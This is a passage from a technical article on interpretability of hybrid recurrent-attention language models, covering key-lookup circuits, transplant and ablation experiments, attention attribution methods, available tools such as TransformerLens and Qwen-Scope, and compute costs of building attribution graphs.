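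In Nemotron-H and Granite-H, the vector acted as a key up to the last attention layer and as an answer after it. In Nemotron-H, eight heads in that layer accounted for nearly all of the lookup. The recurrent layers before that layer carried the key. In all four hybrids tested, replacing the outputs of selected recurrent layers with those from a story about Bob moved part of the lookup from Alice to Bob.

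Identifying the exact layers was harder. In Nemotron-H, swapping control layers created almost as much of Bob's lookup as swapping the selected ones, but only the selected layers were needed for Alice's lookup. The recurrent layers may not compute the key alone. In all five hybrids that alternate the two layer types, a linear classifier read the key from the residual stream much more accurately after an attention layer than before it. Attention may therefore find "Alice" first, and recurrent layers may then carry the name to a later attention layer that finds the garden.

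### Transfer between architectures

The Address block works similarly enough in gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 that one model's block can replace the other's. Zeng and colleagues replaced one model's Address block with another's and connected the two models with linear maps fitted to their activations, without changing either model's weights.

| Donor | Receiver | Block removed | Linear map instead | Donor's block |
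|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Granite 4.0 1B | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.92 |
| Granite 4.0 1B | Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Granite 4.0 7B | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.94 |
| Granite 4.0 7B | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

*Values are the receiver's accuracy on the main format. In the last row, the researchers cut off Qwen3.5-9B after layer 19 so that later readers couldn't compensate. Its intact accuracy there is 0.75.*

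The weak result in the last row may reflect a mismatch in structure, because Granite 4.0 7B has two Address blocks with a softmax layer between them. In the other cases, the donor's recurrence was essential, since accuracy was at most 0.28 when its block was inserted with the recurrent outputs set to zero. Another useful control would be to insert one of the donor's other recurrent blocks. If that also worked, the transfer would show only that many blocks can copy a recent word to the end of the prompt.

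### Why removal understates a block's role

In larger models, the gap between removal and transplant becomes hard to ignore:

| Model | Address blocks | Accuracy after removal | Answers redirected by transplant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 1 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 5 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 3 | 0.34 | 0.75 |

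Transplanting all five Address blocks of the 27-billion-parameter model together redirected 98% of answers, even though removal tests alone would make these blocks seem irrelevant. No single block can do this in the two largest models, because each one guides only some of the readers. Larger models tend to have more backup, but the 35-billion-parameter model, which uses a mixture of experts, is an exception.

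Transformers are known to compensate for removed parts. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when one attention layer is knocked out, another increases its effect. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) disputes part of this account, arguing that the opposing influence already exists in the intact model and isn't a response to damage. For the 4- and 9-billion-parameter models, Zeng and colleagues likewise propose that the recurrent blocks after the Address block already carry a weaker signal about the queried key. The stronger signal normally dominates, but when it is gone, the weaker one is enough for the later readers.

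Accuracy after removal is therefore a poor way to check a circuit. The Address block's role showed up in the reader's attention and the logit gap but not in accuracy. A transplant is better still, because it keeps the block working and changes only the information it carries.

### What else the recurrent state controls

Recurrent layers also influence the form of the answer. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) had models read a context, then emptied either the attention cache, which holds the softmax layers' keys and values, or the recurrent state before asking the question. They tested Qwen3.5 and Falcon-H1, which runs attention and Mamba side by side in each layer.

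| Task | Qwen3.5-4B, both memories | Recurrent state only | Attention cache only | Falcon-H1-3B, both memories | Recurrent state only | Attention cache only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a value by key | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| Find an item by position | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.83 |
| Answer in a given language | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.01 |
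| Adopt a persona | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.06 |

Emptying a memory puts the model in an unusual state, which could itself cause some of the failures. The researchers therefore also combined the attention cache from one context with the recurrent state from another. The two contexts had different dictionary values and asked for different languages. In at least 99% of trials with the models in the table, the answer used the value from the attention cache's context and the language from the recurrent state's context. In the largest Falcon model, this happened in about 71% of trials. In the two larger Falcon models, persona also survived better in the attention cache than in the recurrent state (0.29 against 0.25 in one and 0.33 against 0.18 in the other).

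The recurrent state seems to retain the general meaning of a list better than its exact words. With only the recurrent state, Qwen3.5-4B wrongly reported that "sleep" had appeared in lists of related words such as "bed" and "pillow". It made this kind of mistake on 87% of such lists, compared with 10% for unrelated words.

The 89% for key lookup without the recurrent state is compatible with the Encode–Address circuit, because Afendulev and colleagues emptied only the memory of the context. The model then processed the question normally, and the question contains the key, so the recurrent layers could have built the query from the question alone.

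The zeros for recurrent retrieval also don't rule out a small effect, because exact-match scoring misses small changes in probability. In four of the seven hybrids tested in *The Key Handoff*, the recurrent layers after the last attention layer could still look up a fact in their own memory. Replacing that fact multiplied the odds of the new location by 1.3 to 2.7, but didn't change the model's first choice while attention worked normally.

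Anyone repeating these experiments should check that the model uses the restored state. Afendulev and colleagues warn that most public implementations of hybrid layers silently ignore it when the question is fed in as a single chunk of several tokens. In one model, restoring the state had no effect until they fed in the question one token at a time.

An attribution graph might show the influence on language. If the layer writes "answer in French" into its state as content and later reads it out, the graph can trace the path through values. If the instruction works by changing gates or queries, the graph would miss it. The cache experiments don't distinguish between these two routes.

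### The missing edge

When the model answers "wood" in the dictionary task, a standard attribution graph would show features for "wood" at the dictionary entry feeding the output through the reader. It would not show why the reader attended to that entry, because the graph treats the attention weight of 0.83 as fixed. "Mango" in the question might have edges through other routes, but none would represent its effect on the reader's query.

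In Zeng and colleagues' transplant intervention, the frozen graph predicts that the reader keeps attending to "mango" and contributes the same amount to the output. The real model instead answers with the other key's value in 99% of cases. In their removal intervention, the graph predicts that the reader's attention stays at 0.83. The real attention falls to 0.06, but the answer is still "wood", so a researcher who checked only the answer would wrongly conclude that the graph was right.

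### Attributing attention scores to pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a way to fill this gap in transformers. They write the residual stream at each token as a sum of SAE features, a constant and an error. The attention score then splits into one term for each pair of features, plus terms that involve the constant or the errors. Ranking the terms by size shows which pairs account for the score. Neuronpedia's query-key tracing for Qwen3-1.7B also splits the score by feature pair.

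To connect these explanations to a graph, one also has to know which heads carried each edge. For a feature $i$ at token $s$ and a feature $j$ at token $t$ one layer later, the share of head $h$ is

$$z_i^{(s)} z_j^{(t)}\; A^h_{ts}\; f_j^{\top} W^h_{OV} f_i$$

Here $z_i^{(s)}$ is the activation of feature $i$ at token $s$, and $f_i$ is its decoder vector. The calculation works only between adjacent layers, because the number of routes grows exponentially with distance. At each layer, a route can go through any head or skip the layer, so crossing five layers with 32 heads each gives $33^5$, or about 39 million, routes. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing SAE features at every layer, so that each edge passes through at most one attention layer. The drawback is that edges through the MLPs lose the linearity they would have with transcoders.

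The method explained the "Aunt Sally" prompt, which the earlier graphs couldn't explain. One set of heads copies information about "Aunt" to the first "Sally". When "Aunt" recurs, other heads search for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular. Removing the aunt-and-uncle features from the keys of these heads made Haiku stop predicting "Sally" and give generic aunt names instead.

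This intervention needed 3–10% of the heads. When the researchers also froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, fewer than half as many were enough. They suspect that later heads compensate when their patterns aren't frozen, which would be another case of backup hiding a component's role.

A large term in the sum doesn't always affect attention, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Suppose the reader compares eight dictionary entries. The Address block adds 6 to the score of "mango", a general preference for dictionary entries adds 3 to all eight, and an unrelated feature adds 1 to "cherry". "Mango" gets 98% of the attention. Removing the Address block would reduce that to 10%, while removing the general preference would leave it unchanged. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) accounts for this by measuring how much a component's contribution varies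 across tokens. In the example, the standard deviation is 2.0 for the Address block, 0.3 for the feature that favours "cherry", and 0 for the general preference.

### When the query comes from a recurrent state

The following extension to hybrids is an inference from these methods, not a published result. Let $R_{ts}$ be the matrix that carries content from token $s$ to token $t$ through a recurrent layer when the layer's gates, keys and queries are frozen. For gated DeltaNet, $R_{ts}$ is everything between the two feature vectors in the earlier edge formula, summed over heads.

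The layer adds $R_{ts} f_i z_i^{(s)}$ to the residual stream at token $t$, where the reader computes its query. Feature $i$ at token $s$ and feature $j$ at token $r$ therefore contribute

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\; z_i^{(s)} z_j^{(r)}\; \big(W_Q R_{ts} f_i\big)^{\top} \big(W_K f_j\big)$$

to the reader's score for token $r$. Unlike the transformer version, each term involves three tokens. In the dictionary task, $s$ is "mango" in the question, $t$ is the last token of the prompt, and $r$ is the entry "mango=wood". A graph with these terms could show that the reader selected the entry because "mango" appeared in the question. As in a transformer, one would also have to freeze the normalisation and account for any position encoding in the reader.

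The formula covers one recurrent layer, but the Address block of Qwen3.5-9B has three, with MLPs between them. Transplanting any one of these layers alone never changed the answer, so the graph would have to include paths through all three. Granite 4.0 1B would be easier to start with, because transplanting its layer 23 alone redirected 93% of answers and its Mamba-2 layers have no erase factors.

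Connecting the scores to the final answer is harder because softmax is nonlinear. The simplest approach, using the gradient of the attention weight, fails when attention is already concentrated. In the example with eight entries, the gradient predicts that removing the Address block's 6 points would lower the attention to "mango" by 0.12, but the real drop is 0.88. Comparing two complete runs avoids this error, and Zeng and colleagues' pairs of prompts with different questions would suit this method.

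The extended graph would still hold the recurrent layer's own keys, queries and gates constant, so it wouldn't explain why the state carried "mango" to the end of the prompt instead of another word. Zeng and colleagues' results suggest that this may not be a serious limitation here. Giving the Address block the other prompt's vector at the final token never redirected the answer. That vector largely determines the query and output gate that the block's first layer uses to read its state, so these two frozen quantities probably don't specify the target. The target must come from what the layers wrote at earlier tokens, through the values, the keys or the gates that control writing.

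One could separate these by repeating the state transplant with only the values taken from the other prompt, leaving all keys, queries and gates unchanged. If this still redirected nearly all the answers, the frozen recurrence would be enough to trace the query back to the question. If it did not, a graph of the dictionary task would also need edges into the recurrent layer's keys and gates.

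## What tools exist for tracing current hybrid models, and what would a full graph cost?

Building an attribution graph for a hybrid requires transcoders for the model's MLPs and access to its gates, keys and queries. As of December 2026, open-source software provides this access for Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5, but no one appears to have published transcoders or an attribution graph for any hybrid. Once the transcoders exist, a graph for a 1,000-token prompt would take minutes to hours of computing. A full graph for 100,000 tokens would take years on a single processor.

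### Reading out the gates

TransformerLens has supported hybrids since version 3.0, released in April 2026. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) describes this support as "rough, proof-of-concept". The library wraps a model's original code and adds hooks, which are points where a researcher can read or change an intermediate value.

While the model reads a prompt, each gated DeltaNet layer has 13 hooks. They cover its input and output, the queries, keys and values before and after the convolution, the write strength before and after its sigmoid, the logarithm of the decay, the output of the recurrence, and the input to the output gate. This is nearly everything the edge formula needs. Stop-gradients at the hooks for queries, keys, decay and write strength would freeze the token-to-token weights. The SiLU on the values and the final normalisation happen between hooks, so a researcher would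 have to rewrite both. The recurrent state has no hook, but a researcher can rebuild it from the keys, values and gates.

During text generation, only the hooks for the layer's input and output work, because TransformerLens switches to the model's original code. This is a minor problem for attribution, since one can feed the full text back in as a prompt and use all 13 hooks. It is more of a problem for experiments that change a gate or a key during generation.

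The softmax layers of Qwen3.5 need an extra step too. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures.qwen3_5 module*, half of their query projection produces an output gate, which a local replacement model would also have to freeze. Qwen3-Next is harder still because it has mixture-of-experts layers. Work on other hybrids continues, and a GitCode mirror of the TransformerLens commit log records a fix for a generation crash in newer hybrids such as Nemotron-H and Falcon-H1.

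### Qwen-Scope

Features for Qwen3.5 are already available. Alibaba's Qwen team released SAEs for seven of its models and describes them in *Qwen-Scope* (2026). Four of the seven are hybrids:

| Model | Layers, all with SAEs | Features per layer | Active features per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 24 | 32K | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 64K | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 80K | 50 or 100 |
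| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 40 | 32K or 128K | 50 or 100, respectively |

According to Alibaba Cloud, the team trained them on 500 million tokens from the models' own pretraining data, and almost none of the features are dead (nearly all activate on some text). This doesn't show how accurately the SAEs reconstruct the residual stream. For comparison, Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5-4B TopK SAE · Layer 18* reports that a separately trained SAE for one layer of a smaller hybrid explained 86.6% of the variance on code and reasoning prompts.

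The Qwen team also left out activations with extremely large norms when training its SAEs. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which tested six of the SAEs for the transformer Qwen3-8B, notes that the exact threshold is unspecified. These outliers are most common at the first token of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, so the hybrids may be less affected. But an attribution graph includes every token, and a badly reconstructed token produces a large error node.

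SAEs alone don't make a replacement model because they describe what the residual stream contains, not how a layer changed it. Suppose a feature for Paris has a strength of 5 after one layer and 5.2 after the next. The two SAEs show the feature in both places, but not which earlier features made the MLP add the 0.2. A transcoder would show this, but Qwen-Scope covers only the residual stream. A comparison in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope, two similar collections for transformers, do include transcoders.

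Qwen-Scope could still support a rougher graph without new training, like the SAE-based graphs that Kamath and colleagues built for transformers. This approach should work for Qwen3.5-9B if the recurrences are frozen, although the edges through the MLPs would be less reliable than with transcoders.

### No hybrid in the graph-building tools

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) introduced the main open-source library for attribution graphs. In May 2026, the PyPI page for *circuit-tracer*, a package built from a fork of the library, listed transcoders for Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS, all of which are transformers.

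Neuronpedia lets users browse the Qwen-Scope features. As of July 2026, its page *Qwen3.5-9B Base* also had a viewer for attention heads, which covered only the eight softmax layers, but it had no circuit tracing. Neuronpedia's page *Qwen3-4B*, for a transformer of the same family, has transcoders and a button for generating graphs, though prompts were initially limited to 64 tokens, as Lin (2025) explained in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*. Neuronpedia's Complete Replacement Model graphs are also for a transformer.

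### What the transcoders would cost

A transcoder for one layer of Qwen3.5-9B with as many features as the Qwen-Scope SAE would have about 540 million parameters, since its encoder and decoder are each a 65,536 by 4,096 matrix. Transcoders for all 32 layers would have 17 billion parameters, nearly twice as many as the model itself. Cross-layer transcoders with the same number of features would have about 150 billion, because of their additional decoder vectors.

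Storing the training data also takes a lot of space, because the input and output of every MLP come to 524 kilobytes per token, or 262 terabytes for 500 million tokens. *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen et al., 2025) recommends a buffer of a million or more tokens that is refilled during training. For a single layer of Qwen3.5-9B, a million tokens would need only 16 gigabytes. Per-layer transcoders are therefore the practical choice for a first attempt, since researchers can train them one at a time.

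### Storing the token-to-token weights

There are two ways to calculate the edges through the recurrent layers. The first is to work out and store every token-to-token weight. The configuration of Qwen3.5-9B on Hugging Face specifies 24 gated DeltaNet layers with 16 key heads and 32 value heads each. Two value heads share each key head, but every value head has its own decay and write strength and therefore its own weights. The number of weights for a prompt of $T$ tokens is

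$$24 \times 32 \times \frac{T(T+1)}{2} = 768 \times \frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

For 1,000 tokens, this gives 384 million weights, or 0.77 gigabytes at two bytes each. For 100,000 tokens, it gives 3.84 trillion weights, or 7.7 terabytes. The TransformerLens function for these weights, which also omits the erase factor, needs twice as much space because it stores the empty half of each matrix. Its documentation recommends it only for short texts.

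### Using a backward pass

The second way is the backward pass with stop-gradients. One pass from a target feature gives the weights of all the edges into it, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes for transformers. In a frozen recurrent layer, the pass carries a matrix $H_t$, of the same size as the recurrent state, from the last token to the first:

$$H_t = q_t\,\bar{o}_t^{\top} + A_{t+1}^{\top} H_{t+1}, \qquad \bar{v}_t = \beta_t H_t^{\top} k_t$$

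Here $\bar{o}_t$ is the target's sensitivity to the head's output at token $t$, and $\bar{v}_t$ is the target's sensitivity to the value written there. In the earlier two-token example, where the query after both writes is $(1, 0)$, the pass changes the query to $(0.36, -0.48)$ as it moves back past the second token. The dot product of this new query with $k_1$ is 0.36, the correct weight of the first token.

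The pass needs the queries, keys and gates, but not the past states, because the frozen keys and queries receive no gradient. The queries, keys and gates come to about 4,160 numbers per token in each recurrent layer. Across all recurrent layers, they take up 0.2 gigabytes for 1,000 tokens and 20 gigabytes for 100,000. Both methods also need the frozen sigmoid factors, output gates and divisors, which take up about twice as much space again.

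The matrix sizes give an estimate of the computation. For each token, the value and output projections of one recurrent layer take about 67 million additions and multiplications, and the recurrence takes 3.7 million. The MLPs add nothing, because the backward pass stops at their outputs. Across all 32 layers, the steps whose computation grows linearly with prompt length take about 2 billion operations per token.

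The eight softmax layers also need compute that grows quadratically with prompt length. They have 128 heads of dimension 256, and each head takes about 1,000 operations per pair of tokens if the program recomputes the attention weights instead of storing them. These operations make up 3% of the whole pass at 1,000 tokens but about three-quarters at 100,000.

| | 1,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
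| Storage for all recurrent token-to-token weights | 0.77 GB | 7.7 TB |
| Storage for queries, keys and gates instead | 0.2 GB | 20 GB |
| One backward pass, recurrent layers only | 1.7 trillion operations | 170 trillion operations |
| One backward pass, all layers | 2.1 trillion operations | 860 trillion operations |
| Time for 7,500 target features | 3 minutes | 18 hours |
| Time for all target features | 35 minutes | 2.7 years |

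*Times assume a processor that sustains 100 trillion operations per second.*

The last row assumes 100 active features per token across all layers, which is typical of the cross-layer transcoders that Ameisen and colleagues trained. Per-layer transcoders with 50 active features in each of the 32 layers would produce 16 times as many targets, and the graph for 1,000 tokens would take about nine hours. Apart from this assumption, the times are overestimates, because a target in an early layer or near the start of the text needs only part of a pass.

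The compute for one pass through the recurrent layers grows linearly with prompt length, and so does the number of targets, so the compute for the full graph grows at least quadratically, as does the graph's size. With 100 features per token, the graph could have 5 billion edges between features at 1,000 tokens and 50 trillion at 100,000. The larger graph would take up 100 terabytes, more than would be needed for the token-to-token weights that the backward pass avoids storing.

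In practice, researchers would limit the number of targets. The package on PyPI keeps at most 7,500 feature nodes by default, which would make even the long prompt feasible. But that averages one node for every 13 tokens, and the selection could easily miss information to which many tokens each contribute a little. Lindsey and colleagues also list long texts as an open problem for transformers, and ask whether such graphs would concentrate on a few tokens or spread over many.

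### Tests for a hybrid graph

The simplest test is arithmetic. The edges into each feature, together with any constant offsets, should add up to its value before the threshold. A program that left out the erase factor would fail. Passing shows only that the calculation is right. Whether the graph describes the original model requires other tests, for which the results on transformers provide a yardstick:

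| Test | Result on transformers |
|---|---|
| Replacement model predicts the same next token | 50% of difficult prompts |
| Replacement score, cross-layer transcoders | 0.61 in an example graph |
| Replacement score, per-layer transcoders | 0.37 for the same prompt |
| Completeness score, cross-layer and per-layer | 0.80 and 0.78 for the same prompt |
| Rank correlation between predicted and measured effects on features | 0.72 |
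| Similarity of a perturbation's effects one layer later | Cosine of about 0.8, squared error of about 0.4 |

*All values are from Ameisen and colleagues.*

**Agreement with the original model's outputs** should be measured at several prompt lengths, with the recurrent layers running normally. A transcoder's error can change a later layer's keys and gates, which affects what the state retains for the rest of the text, and a test on short prompts would miss most of this effect.

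The replacement score depends on the share of influence that comes from error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to one. If the output gets 0.8 of its input from a feature and 0.2 from an error node, and the feature gets half of its input from a token and half from another error node, the replacement score is $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$. The completeness score is more lenient because each important node whose direct inputs are mostly explained counts toward it, even if those inputs trace back to error nodes.

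Both scores need careful interpretation in a hybrid. They use absolute values, so small contributions of opposite sign don't cancel. In the earlier example of interference, the one useful edge would therefore count for only a sixth of the influence. The scores also exclude everything the graph freezes, so a graph could reach a perfect replacement score without explaining why the model kept one token in its state and erased another.

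Matching the model's outputs more closely does not guarantee a better graph. On GPT-2, Lindsey and colleagues trained a set of transcoders further to match the original model's predictions. The KL divergence from the original fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705.

**Interventions on features** are the most direct test of the mechanism. In a transformer, the graph's predictions get worse with every layer between the intervention and the measurement. In a hybrid, they may also get worse with every token in between, so researchers should report results by distance in both layers and tokens. They should also measure changes in attention and logits, since an intervention can have an effect without changing the answer, as it did for the Address block.

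Researchers could run each intervention twice in the original model, once with the gates, keys, queries and attention patterns held at their original values and once with them free to change. If the graph's prediction is wrong in the first run, the error comes from the transcoders or the other frozen factors. The difference between the two runs measures how much of the effect passes through the parts of the layers that the graph holds constant.
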